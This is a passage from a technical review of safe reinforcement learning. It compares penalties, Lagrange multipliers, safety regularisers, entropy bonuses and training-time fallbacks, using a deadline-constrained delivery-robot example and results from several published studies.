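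In a smaller experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding lava, and a quarter of the time a random action replaced the one it chose. They tried penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

A fixed penalty cannot make the robot late 5% of the time. If the penalty is below 15, the robot is late for 20% of its deliveries, and if it is above 15, the robot is never late. At exactly 15, both routes are worth 7, so every mixture of them is equally good, including always taking the bonus route. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that their result does not extend to problems that permit some risk. The right penalty makes the best permitted policy optimal, but also makes policies that exceed the permitted risk optimal.

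The usual approach to a CMDP is to adjust the penalty, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, as training goes on. If $J_C$ is the current policy's expected cost and $d$ is the limit, the agent learns to maximise return minus $\lambda(J_C - d)$, and the multiplier follows the rule

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is within it. The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the penalty changes.

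For the delivery robot, $J_C$ is the rate of lateness and $d$ is 0.05. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and the robot finds its best route after every update. On the bonus route its lateness rate is 0.15 above $d$, so $\lambda$ rises by 1.5. On the direct route the rate is 0.05 below $d$, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.5. Starting from 14.7, $\lambda$ goes to 16.2, 15.7, 15.2 and then back to 14.7. The robot takes the bonus route in one round out of four, so its average lateness is exactly 5%, but no single policy has that rate. If training stops while the robot's policy is to take the bonus route, the finished robot is late for one delivery in five.

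With neural networks, the policy also takes time to respond to a change in the penalty, which can make the swings larger. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues explain in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the multiplier oscillates because it depends on the accumulated violations, and that the agent therefore often breaks the limit during training. A common remedy, based on the PID controllers used in devices such as thermostats, sets the multiplier from how far the agent is over the limit now, how far it has been over in total, and how fast its cost is changing.

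Spoor and colleagues compared the basic rule with a PID version on eight simulated driving and walking tasks with state-based costs, using 10 runs for each setting. Their PID version left out the rate-of-change term, as is common in practice. Neither rule was consistently better. In one task, the robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards with a cost limit of 10. The basic rule kept the cost to 9.1 but had a return of only 6.6, while the PID version had a return of 22.3 at a cost of 27.5. In a button-pressing task with a limit of 25, the PID version stayed just within the limit and the basic rule exceeded it. Results also varied widely between runs, so a method that met the limit on average could still break it in a particular run. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

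The multiplier rises only after the agent has failed, which is why Yang, Wang and colleagues call the method a "post-violation remedial" approach in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. If the delivery robot starts with $\lambda = 0$ and makes 100 deliveries between updates, $\lambda$ takes ten updates to reach 15, and about 200 parcels arrive late in that time. Starting with a high multiplier would prevent most of these failures, but the robot would at first give up more return than the limit requires.

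### Penalising only one kind of failure

Most robots can fail in more than one way, and a penalty for one failure changes how attractive the others are. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a crowded lobby, with a 2% chance of a collision. Arriving earns 10 points, a collision loses 1,000, and missing the time limit has no penalty. Crossing then scores $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = -10.2$ on average, whereas waiting at the door until time runs out scores 0, so the robot never crosses.

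This is a learned version of the freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010. The cause was different in the planners they studied, which froze because they predicted each pedestrian's path separately and did not account for people making room for a robot. Trautman and Krause argued that even very accurate predictions of this kind would not help, and that the planner should model how people and robots respond to each other. A timeout penalty above 10.2 would get the delivery robot across the lobby, but it would not correct a planner's mistaken estimate of the risk.

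The timeout penalty also encourages the agent to take risks near the deadline. Malmir and colleagues' experiment penalized timeouts and collisions equally. With equal penalties, a robot that can observe the remaining time and is otherwise certain to be late loses nothing by making a dash that ends in a collision nine times out of ten. The ratio of the two penalties determines how high a risk of collision the robot will accept to avoid missing the deadline, so the designer has to choose it deliberately.

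A penalty for each step causes the opposite problem, because it gives the agent a reason to end the episode in any way it can. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states. The agent loses 1 point per move, the goal is two moves from the start and an unsafe state is one move away. If moving into the unsafe state carries no extra penalty, the agent loses 1 point by failing at once and 2 by succeeding, so the best policy is to fail. The agent heads for the goal only if the penalty for the unsafe state is greater than 2. More generally, the penalty for a crash has to exceed the total step penalty for the longest attempt the designer wants the agent to make. The same problem arises if the designer penalizes timeouts but not crashes, since a robot running late could then avoid the penalty by hitting a wall.

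Measures that prevent falls can make an agent slower. Many simulated walking tasks give the robot an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every time step it hasn't fallen. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their tasks because it builds the safety objective into the reward. In a task with a deadline, the same bonus would reward the robot for taking longer, because the bonus would stop when it arrived.

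*Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (2025) avoids choosing a ratio by treating reaching the goal and avoiding hazards as two hard constraints, with no Lagrange multiplier. The learned value indicates whether the agent can satisfy both constraints.

### Penalties that make the agent give up

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* shows how abruptly an agent can go from unsafe to useless. The experiments use SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns, or find an exit, without disturbing the others. Each disturbance counts as a side effect, and the experimenters trained agents with a range of penalties for them.

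In the removal task, small penalties made little difference to performance or safety. When the penalty rose above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and at slightly larger penalties side effects fell to nearly zero because the agent stopped attempting the task. No intermediate penalty balanced the two well, because safety improved only once performance had fallen. In the creation task, every trained agent scored worse than one that did nothing. In the navigation task, larger penalties reduced side effects somewhat, but no agent reliably learned to avoid the fragile patterns.

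Doing nothing compares so well because of the scoring rule. An agent could earn up to 75 points for the task and up to 25 for finishing early, and could lose up to 200 for side effects. Using all 1,000 steps without doing anything scored 0. With a real deadline, inactivity would itself be a failure, so a timeout penalty would stop an agent from avoiding a negative score by doing nothing. But finishing on time would still conflict with avoiding side effects if the agent could finish on time only by disturbing other patterns. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a similar problem when the aim is to eliminate violations altogether. Constrained algorithms either keep violating the constraint or become safe but perform very poorly.

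A penalty can also prevent the agent from ever finding the goal. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained a simulated spaceship to reach a target between walls. An episode ended when the ship reached the target, touched a wall or hit the time limit, which was 15 seconds in one task and 45 in the other. Reaching the target earned 1,000 points, and nothing else earned a reward. To discourage crashes, they added a penalty of 1,000 points for being too close to a wall and tried six definitions of "too close".

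None of the six prevented crashes, and returns became highly negative. At that rate, a single step too near the wall cancelled the whole reward for arriving. Dalal and colleagues had more success with a separate layer that corrected the ship's actions near the walls. The ship never crashed, and because its episodes no longer ended early, it found the target quickly. They counted only contact with a wall as a violation, so a ship that ran out of time missed the reward but was not penalized.

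### Answers cut off at a token limit

Developers of language models also have to decide how to score a timeout, which happens when a model reaches the token limit before finishing its answer. They can score the answer as wrong, leave it out of the training update, or apply a penalty that grows as its length approaches the limit.

Counting unfinished answers as wrong can favour different behaviour from leaving them out. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a long method, which runs over the limit in 40% of attempts and is right in 90% of the rest, or by a short method that is right 60% of the time. If unfinished answers count as wrong, the long method succeeds in $0.6 \times 0.9 = 54\%$ of attempts, so training favours the short one. If the developer leaves them out, the long method appears to be right 90% of the time, so training favours it.

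Whether it is better to penalize answers that exceed the limit or omit them from training depends on whether the limit will still apply when people use the model. If the limit exists only to save computing time during training, it resembles an artificial cut-off, and omitting these answers avoids punishing sound reasoning for its length. If users face the same limit, omitting them hides real failures. This may be only part of why *DAPO* and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reached different conclusions. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* allowed 32,000 tokens, and an answer that exceeds such a long limit may be more likely to have gone wrong than to be sound but long.

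*DAPO* also describes the gradual penalty. It starts 4,096 tokens before the hard limit of 20,480 and rises linearly to its full size at the limit, so long answers lose points before they are long enough to be cut off. A similar scheme for the delivery robot could start at zero for arrival at step 8 and reach the full penalty $p$ at step 10. The penalty for arriving at step 9 would then be $0.5p$, and the bonus route would be worth $10 - 0.8 \times 0.5p - 0.2p = 10 - 0.6p$. A full penalty of just over 5, compared with 15 before, would make the robot take the direct route, but the robot would also lose points for deliveries that arrived on time.

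## What does a safety regulariser do to the policy an agent learns?

A penalty takes effect only when the agent fails, so the agent has to experience failures, or learn to predict them, before it avoids them. A safety regulariser can pull the agent towards a safe reference policy from the first episode. But it protects only against the failures that the reference policy avoids, and a policy designed to avoid crashes may not account for the time limit.

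A safety regulariser can change the policy an agent learns by adding a term that measures how far that policy is from a safe one, by mixing a safe controller's actions with the agent's own, or by adding a bonus for keeping many actions available.

### Staying close to a safe agent

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained two agents in parallel. The safe agent's only reward was a signal for avoiding side effects, and it knew nothing about the task. The task agent learned from the task reward, but its loss, the quantity that training minimises, had an extra term:

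$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D(\pi_{\text{task}}, \pi_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two agents' action probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. One of the two distances they tried was the Jensen-Shannon distance,

$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

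It is 0 if one agent chooses each action as often as the other does, and has a maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they never choose the same action. The other approximated the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the bonus route with probability $q$, and the safe agent always takes the direct route. The robot then maximises $7 + 3q - \beta D_{JS}$, and for $\beta$ below about 8.7 its best choice is

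$$q = 1 - \frac{1}{e^{6/\beta} - 1}$$

With $\beta = 5$, the robot takes the bonus route 57% of the time and is late for 11% of its deliveries. With $\beta = 7.1$, it is late for 5%, and above 8.7 it is never late. The distance rises faster and faster as $q$ grows, so the robot can settle on an intermediate rate such as 5%, which a fixed penalty could not produce.

The same term can also make the robot late. Suppose the direct route crosses a crowded lobby, and the safe agent has learned only to avoid collisions, so it always takes the bonus route. A lateness penalty of 16 would normally keep the robot on time. But with this safe agent as the reference, any $\beta$ above 0.58 keeps the robot on the bonus route, where it is late for 20% of its deliveries.

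Miret and colleagues tested their method on SafeLife, the grid puzzles in which an agent creates or removes patterns of cells. They ran both tasks in two settings, one where nothing changes unless the agent acts and one where the patterns also change by themselves. Failure meant disturbing other patterns, and they measured this disturbance after the episode ended. They compared their method with an agent that had side effects subtracted from its reward.

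In the static settings, the two approaches produced similar results. In the changing version of the removal task, the agent with the penalty caused few side effects but did not solve the task, and its episodes stayed long. This is close to a timeout failure, though the experiment did not count it as a safety failure. All the agents with the distance term finished sooner and completed more of the task. In the changing version of the creation task, agents that trained alongside their safe agent finished faster than the agent with the penalty.

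A safe agent could also guide learning on a task it had never seen. Miret and colleagues used a safe agent trained on the still removal task, without further training, for the changing creation task. They did the reverse for the changing removal task. The resulting agents generally matched or outperformed the agent with the penalty. The method is therefore convenient when one environment has many tasks, because the designer needs to train the safe agent only once.

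However, every agent in the experiments had a penalty or a distance term, so the results do not show how much the distance term itself reduced side effects. Miret and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for agents that trained alongside their safe agent and to 0.005 for those that reused one, so the Jensen-Shannon term could add at most 0.007 to the loss. They chose the settings they judged to best balance the task and safety, and reported the version of each agent that finished the test levels fastest. They found that agents with few side effects often did little of the task.

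A deadline would make this worse. In a static puzzle, doing nothing causes no side effects, so a safe agent with no other goal has no reason to move. It would therefore be a poor reference for an agent whose main risk is running out of time. To be useful, the safe agent would need to observe the clock and lose reward for missing the deadline.

### Mixing in a safe controller's actions

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, mix the actions themselves. Their method, RL-AR, takes its safe action from a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the environment to plan several steps ahead. At each step the controller solves

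$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+N-1}} \ J_{\text{end}}(s_{t+N}) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} J(s_{t+i},a_{t+i}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s_{t+i}) \ge 0,\ \ s_{t+i+1} = \tilde f(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})$$

The costs $J$ and $J_{\text{end}}$ define the controller's objective, $\tilde f$ estimates how the environment behaves, and the condition on $g$ keeps each state within safe limits. The controller executes only the first of its $N$ planned actions and then plans again from the new state.

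A second agent learns by trial and error, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard return-maximising algorithm. If the controller proposes $a_{\text{reg}}$ and the learning agent proposes $a_{\text{rl}}$, the system executes

$$a_\beta = \beta\,a_{\text{reg}} + (1-\beta)\,a_{\text{rl}}$$

RL-AR executes a weighted average of the controller's action $a_{\text{reg}}$ and the RL agent's action $a_{\text{rl}}$. A small neural network called the focus module computes the controller's weight, $\beta(s)$, for each state $s$. If $a_{\text{reg}} = 0.2$, $a_{\text{rl}} = 1.0$ and $\beta(s) = 0.9$, the executed action is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.28$.

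Before training starts, Tian and colleagues set $\beta$ to at least 0.999 in every state, so the controller makes almost every decision. After each step, the algorithm stores what happened and what the controller proposed. It then draws a random batch of past steps and uses them to update its estimates of return, then the learning agent's policy, then $\beta$. It moves $\beta$ towards the mixture with the highest estimated return. It keeps two estimates of return and uses the lower one, to avoid choosing an action only because its return was overestimated. The more often the agent visits a state, the more batches that state appears in and the more it influences $\beta$. The focus module also learns slowly, at one-sixtieth of the policy's learning rate.

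In the main experiments, RL-AR controlled two blood glucose simulations, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. Failure meant leaving a safe range, which ended the episode. RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes of any task.

### Three results about the mixture

Tian and colleagues prove that the average mixed action solves a regularised problem:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_\beta] = \arg\min_a\ \|a - \bar a_{\text{rl}}\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\|a - a_{\text{reg}}\|^2$$

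where $\bar a_{\text{rl}}$ is the learning agent's average action, and the distances take account of how much its actions vary. When $\beta = 0.9$, the weight on staying near the controller is $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and at 0.999 it is 999. In the example, the quantity to minimise is $(a-1)^2 + 9(a-0.2)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $20a = 5.6$, so $a = 0.28$, as before.

The equivalence requires squared distances. The published formula has no squares, but the proof in the appendix defines the norm as $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, which is already a squared distance. With ordinary distances, the example would minimise $|a-1| + 9|a-0.2|$. This equals 0.8 at $a = 0.2$ and 1.44 at $a = 0.28$, so the controller's action alone would be optimal. The proof also contains an error in the variance of the mixed action, but this does not affect the average.

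Mixing also shrinks the random variation that the learning agent uses to explore. At $\beta = 0.9$, the variation is a tenth of its original size, and at 0.999 a thousandth. This keeps early training safe but makes the agent slow to discover behaviour the controller would not produce.

The second result limits how far the mixture's expected return can differ from the controller's:

$$|V^{\pi_\beta}(s) - V^{\pi_{\text{reg}}}(s)| \le |\mathcal S|\,\Delta a\,(1-\beta(s))\left[\frac{L_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_P R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]$$

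Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward per step and $\Delta a$ is the gap between the two proposed actions. $L_R$ and $L_P$ limit how quickly rewards and transition probabilities, respectively, change with the action. The possible difference shrinks as $\beta$ approaches 1.

This cannot be correct as written, because it uses $\beta$ only at the starting state. If $\beta$ is 1 there and 0 in the next state, the formula implies no difference, but the two policies can behave differently from the second step onwards. The proof applies the starting state's value to every state. Using the largest value of $(1-\beta)\Delta a$ in any state would fix this.

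The bound is also very loose. For the 275 position-time pairs of the five-by-five grid, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_R = L_P = R_{\max} = 1$, $\Delta a = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.999$ everywhere, the formula allows a difference in return of 2,200, although returns can only lie between −100 and 100. A tighter version of the same argument removes $|\mathcal S|$, because the discounted visits to all states sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This lowers the limit to 8, which is small enough to be useful. But the limit is on a difference in return, so we can learn little from it about missed deadlines unless the return includes a penalty for them.

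The third result gives the condition for $\beta$ to reach 0. It applies if the learning agent converges to the best policy, and the best action in a state is unique and differs from the controller's. Any weight on the controller's action then makes the combined action worse, so the best value of $\beta$ is 0. Where the controller already chooses the best action, $\beta$ makes no difference. In practice the focus module can only approach 0, and whether the learning agent converges depends on the experience it gathers while the controller still largely determines the actions taken.

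Once $\beta$ is near 0, the regulariser has little effect. The finished policy maximises return, so it avoids failure only if failure lowers the return enough. Tian and colleagues' four main tasks each include a penalty of 10,000 or 100,000 points for leaving the permitted range. The delivery robot has no such penalty, so even if it started with a perfectly punctual controller and learned in this way, it would end up on the bonus route, late for one delivery in five. In SARL, by contrast, $\beta$ stays fixed, so the regulariser still pulls the finished policy towards the safe agent.

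### When the controller's model is wrong

Early in training, RL-AR can only be as safe as its controller, and the controller depends on its model. Tian and colleagues tested this in the simpler of the two glucose tasks, where the controller gives insulin after a meal and failure means that blood glucose leaves its safe range. Without updating the model, they varied the simulated patient's $n$, the rate at which insulin leaves the blood, and $p_2$, the rate at which its effect wears off. At low values, each dose acts for longer than the model predicts.

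In the first 100 training episodes for each combination, failures appeared only when $p_2$ and $n$ were both at most three-eighths of their values in the model. The main glucose experiment, which had no failures, was already close to this region, with $p_2$ at about 35% of the model's value but $n$ at 71%.

The controller caused all the failures by acting on its misleading model. In the worst cases it failed from the start, but $\beta$ then fell quickly and the learning agent took over. When the controller performed well, $\beta$ fell more slowly because the learning agent found it harder to improve on the controller. The method can therefore recover from a bad controller, but only after the failures have happened.

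A model that is wrong about speed would be a serious problem for a robot with a deadline. The direct route takes 8 steps and the limit is 10, so a robot that moves at less than 80% of the speed in its model will be late. Replanning at every step does not help, because the robot is already on the fastest route.

### Keeping many actions open

Entropy regularisation needs no reference policy. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same action, and $\ln n$ if it chooses equally among $n$ actions. The agent maximises

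$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy and the temperature $\alpha$ sets its importance. Researchers usually add this bonus to encourage exploration, and it is part of SAC. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, argue that it also makes the finished policy safer, provided that the agent is forbidden to fail or loses enough points when it does.

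The argument starts from the number of viable actions in each state, meaning actions after which the agent can still avoid failure forever. With four viable actions, a safe policy can have an entropy of up to $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Next to a cliff, where one of the four actions leads over the edge, the maximum is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. The agent therefore has a reason to keep away from the cliff, and a weaker reason to avoid states that lead towards it.

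Massiani and colleagues first demonstrated this on a small grid with a cliff along part of the bottom row and a target on the right. The agent lost 1 point for each step. At higher temperatures, its most likely path ran further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. When they rewarded only entropy, an agent that started on the left headed for the top-left corner instead of the target.

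They also trained SAC agents without disturbances on two simulated machines, then tested them with random noise added to their actions. One was a pendulum that started upright, earned more reward for leaning towards 40 degrees and failed if it passed 90. At higher temperatures it stayed more upright and withstood more noise. The other was Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a 500-point penalty for reaching an unhealthy state such as a fall. Higher temperatures also made it more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and some agents stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

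With an entropy bonus, the best policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes each fatal action as unlikely as the designer wants, and that above a certain size it also makes the most likely action in every state safe. Designers often use only that action after training. A higher temperature requires a larger penalty, so raising the temperature alone can make the agent less safe. Massiani and colleagues also tested the link between entropy and resistance to noise, but did not prove it.

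All of these failures were state-based. If the state does not include the time, entropy regularisation is likely to cause timeouts, because an agent wanders when it spreads its choices evenly. Even when the agent reaches the goal, a path that keeps well clear of every hazard is usually longer.

If the state includes a clock and arriving in time is an absolute requirement, the same bonus could encourage punctuality. Consider a robot in a corridor that can move forward, wait or move back. If it has exactly enough time to reach the goal, only moving forward is viable. With one spare step it can also wait, and with two it can do any of the three. Spare time gives the robot more viable actions, so it has a reason to get ahead of schedule.

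This effect can be strong. Suppose the robot is eight cells from its goal with ten steps left, its only reward is entropy, and there is no discounting. The best safe policy makes every ten-action sequence that reaches the goal in time equally likely, counting sequences that differ only after arrival as separate. Of the 77 such sequences, 65 start with a forward move, so the robot moves forward first 84% of the time.

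That calculation assumes the robot keeps collecting the entropy bonus after it arrives. If the episode ends on arrival, the bonus ends too, so it rewards the robot for prolonging the episode, like the "alive bonus" in walking tasks. One cell from the goal with ten steps left, the robot would step forward straight away 47% of the time if the bonus continued after arrival, but only once in 1,374 episodes if it stopped. It would still arrive by the deadline, but often with no time to spare, so a single slip could make it late. A designer who wants to use entropy to prevent timeouts should keep the episode running until the deadline, or make up for the bonus the robot loses by arriving early.

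### Deadlines beyond the planning horizon

A controller that plans $N$ steps ahead cannot account for a deadline more than $N$ steps away. Tian and colleagues used a horizon of 100 steps in the simpler glucose task and 20 in the other three main tasks. With a horizon of 20 and a limit of 300 steps, the controller would first account for the deadline at step 280. If the robot were then 30 cells from its destination and could move only one cell per step, no plan could succeed.

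The controller might still arrive in time if its objective rewards progress. For example, if every plan minimises the remaining distance, the robot keeps moving towards its destination even though the plans don't account for the deadline. But nothing in this objective makes the robot speed up when it falls behind, and it may get stuck if the route first leads away from the goal.

A better remedy is to add a condition on the final state of each plan. Let $D(s)$ be the shortest time needed to reach the goal from state $s$. The controller could then require

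$$D(s_{t+N}) \le T - (t+N)$$

With a limit of 300 steps and a horizon of 20, a plan made at step 100 would have to end within 180 steps of the goal. This condition applies the deadline to every plan, but the designer needs a reliable estimate of $D$ and some margin for delays.

Random travel times also cause difficulty, because the controller's model in RL-AR predicts a single next state for each action. It cannot represent a route that takes 9 steps on most days and 13 on others. If the model used the bonus route's usual time of 9 steps, or its average of 9.8, every plan would appear to arrive within the limit. The safety controller could then choose the bonus route and be late for 20% of deliveries, and a $\beta$ near 1 would keep the robot on that route. To avoid this, the controller would have to plan for the slower journey or limit the probability of lateness.

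### A safe reference that is too slow

A controller can be perfectly safe by the usual standard and still guarantee a timeout. Suppose the destination is eight cells away and the limit is ten steps. The controller crawls at 0.2 cells per step to avoid collisions, and the learning agent has already found that it could safely move at 1 cell per step. The mixture then travels as follows:

| Controller's share β | Speed in cells per step | Steps to arrive |
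|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 8 |

The robot misses every deadline until $\beta$ falls to 0.25. If each episode ends at step 10 and the only reward is for arriving, it receives no reward before $\beta$ reaches that value. The algorithm would have no evidence that a faster mixture is better, so $\beta$ might never fall. A reward for progress would help, because the robot could learn, before it ever arrives, that moving faster earns more reward.

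The mixture may also perform worse than either the controller or the learning agent alone. If the controller turns left around an obstacle and the agent turns right, an equal mixture goes straight ahead. The robot may then crash, or hesitate in front of the obstacle until its time runs out. A fallback policy avoids this problem by taking over completely, but it can also be too slow.

These examples suggest that the designer should check how often the reference policy misses its deadlines before training. If the controller misses 20% of its deadlines when it acts alone, a mixture that is almost entirely the controller will probably miss about as many.

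### Swinging up within 400 steps

Tian and colleagues also tested RL-AR on Acrobot, a task where the only way to fail is to run out of time. Acrobot is a simulated two-link arm that hangs from a fixed point. The agent applies torque at the joint between the links to swing the free end above a target height as quickly as possible, and an episode fails if this takes more than 400 steps. To make the controller's model inaccurate, they made the arm's lower link 10% longer than it is in the model.

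The task was expected to be hard for the regulariser because the arm's motion is difficult to control and a time limit is hard to write as a constraint. RL-AR nevertheless swung the tip up in its first episode by relying on the controller, and it avoided failure over about 800 training episodes. A SAC agent pretrained on the inaccurate model still failed many times while training on the real arm. The two agents ended up with similar returns.

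This is direct evidence that a regulariser can prevent timeout failures during training. It worked because the controller could already complete the task in time, not necessarily because the controller accounted for the 400-step limit. Tian and colleagues do not state the controller's horizon or objective for Acrobot. If the horizon was 20 steps, as in most of their other tasks, it covered only a twentieth of the time limit. An objective that raised the tip efficiently would have been enough to prevent timeouts.

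Acrobot also has no conflict between speed and return, since the agent's aim is to finish quickly. SAC failed there because it had not yet learned to swing the arm up, whereas the delivery robot is late because the slower bonus route has a higher return. When the controller's share falls to zero, the Acrobot agent still tries to be fast, but the delivery robot would prefer the bonus route.

Tian and colleagues tried only one time limit and one error in the model, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when there is little time to spare. Their measure of return also makes speed hard to judge. They divided the return by episode length in the main experiments, and appear to have done the same for Acrobot. An agent that loses 1 point per step then scores −1 whether it takes 100 steps or 399, so similar scores do not show that RL-AR and SAC became equally fast.

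## Does training with a fallback make an agent depend on it?

A fallback policy that takes over during training changes the experience the agent learns from. If the fallback corrects every serious mistake, the agent may never learn that its own actions would have failed, and it may start failing once the fallback is removed. The risk depends partly on how the learning algorithm records the steps where the fallback overrides the agent.

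### Recording an overridden action

In state $s$, the agent proposes an action $a_p$, but the fallback executes $a_e$ instead. The environment responds to $a_e$ with a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The agent's choice and the result no longer belong together, so the designer has to decide what the algorithm should store:

| Choice | Stored step |
|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | $(s, a_p, r, s')$ |
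| Credit the executed action | $(s, a_e, r, s')$ |
| Credit the proposed action, with a penalty $c$ for the override | $(s, a_p, r - c, s')$ |

Suppose the delivery robot's fallback has traffic information that the robot lacks. Whenever the robot proposes the bonus route on a slow day, the fallback sends it along the direct route, so no delivery is late. Proposing the bonus route earns $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 7 = 9.4$ on average, compared with 7 for the direct route. If the algorithm credits the reward to the proposed action, the robot learns to propose the bonus route every time. This is the best policy while the fallback is in place, but without the fallback, the robot would be late for one delivery in five.

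Crediting the executed action is even more misleading. The bonus route gets credit only for fast days, when it earns 10, and slow days count as experience of the direct route. A large penalty for lateness would not help in either case, because the robot is never late during training.

With a penalty of $c$ for each override, proposing the bonus route earns $9.4 - 0.2c$, so the robot prefers the direct route once $c$ exceeds 12. It is then punctual with or without the fallback. But if the fallback is permanent, the robot earns 2.4 points less per delivery without being any more punctual. With a penalty below 12, the robot depends on the fallback as much as before.

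The learning algorithm also affects whether the agent comes to depend on the fallback. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they can use a record of the executed action even when the fallback chose it. On-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) assume that the agent's current policy chose every action in the record. PPO makes an action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. If PPO credits the fallback's action and the agent underestimates the state's value, the result of every override looks better than expected. PPO then makes the fallback's action more likely, even if that action was no better than the alternatives.

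Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy algorithms need to record the action the agent proposed. The fallback then counts as part of the environment in which PPO learns to act.

### Removing the fallback after training

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to compare these choices. Run-time assurance is a monitor that checks each proposed action and changes it if it would be unsafe. They trained the agents with PPO and SAC on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. For each combination of settings, they trained 10 agents with different random seeds. They then tested the agents with and without the fallback.

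In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving faster counted as a crash. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and running out of time was also a failure, with the same 1-point penalty as a crash. The fallback enforced speed limits that became stricter near the target, so it guarded against crashes but not timeouts.

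These are the results for PPO with a fallback that simulated the future to check whether a backup controller could still keep the spacecraft safe:

| Docking task | Penalty for overrides | Docked with fallback | Docked without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

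In two dimensions, the agents clearly depended on the fallback, and a penalty of 0.001 for each overridden step reduced the dependence without removing it. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did just as well without the fallback as with it. The pendulum agents trained with the fallback, with or without the penalty, succeeded every time when it was removed.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a fallback always carries a risk of dependence, and that whether a particular agent becomes dependent varies by chance with the random seed. They cite the wider spread of results as evidence. The spread in docking rate cannot show that agents differ by seed, because when each episode either succeeds or fails and 34% succeed, the standard deviation is 47 percentage points whether every agent docks about a third of the time or about a third of the agents always dock and the rest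 never do. The spread in returns also widened, which fits their explanation but could partly reflect variation between one agent's episodes.

The docking rate can also hide dependence on the fallback. With a different fallback, which compared each action's predicted result with a predefined safe set, PPO agents trained without the override penalty docked in 85% of two-dimensional episodes with the fallback and 83% without it. But without it they broke the speed limits on an average of 155 of about 230 steps per episode. They had learned to dock but relied on the fallback to stay within the speed limits. Agents trained with the penalty averaged about one violation.

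Crediting the executed action worked badly with PPO. In the pendulum task, the agents kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps with the fallback, but for an average of 65 steps without it. In the two-dimensional docking task with the predefined safe set, they never docked. SAC agents trained with the same kind of record balanced the pendulum for all 200 steps on their own. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that PPO explored too little because the fallback intervened so often. Another possible reason is that PPO assumes the agent chose every recorded action.

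Hamilton and colleagues found that the most reliable agents across all their experiments trained without a fallback and received a penalty for each violation. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend a fallback with a penalty for overrides.

### Safe in training, unsafe without the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. Their fallback was a safety filter that planned 20 steps ahead. If a proposed action would lead to a violation, the filter replaced it with the closest safe one. They used PPO and credited the reward to the proposed action, after subtracting a penalty of the squared size of the correction times a weight $\alpha$. They started training episodes only from positions where the filter could keep the drone safe.

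With $\alpha = 1$, the agent reached 80% of its final return ten times faster than an agent trained without the filter or any penalty. It also needed only 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200, out of a possible 250. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so needing fewer steps matters most when experience is hard to collect, as on a real drone.

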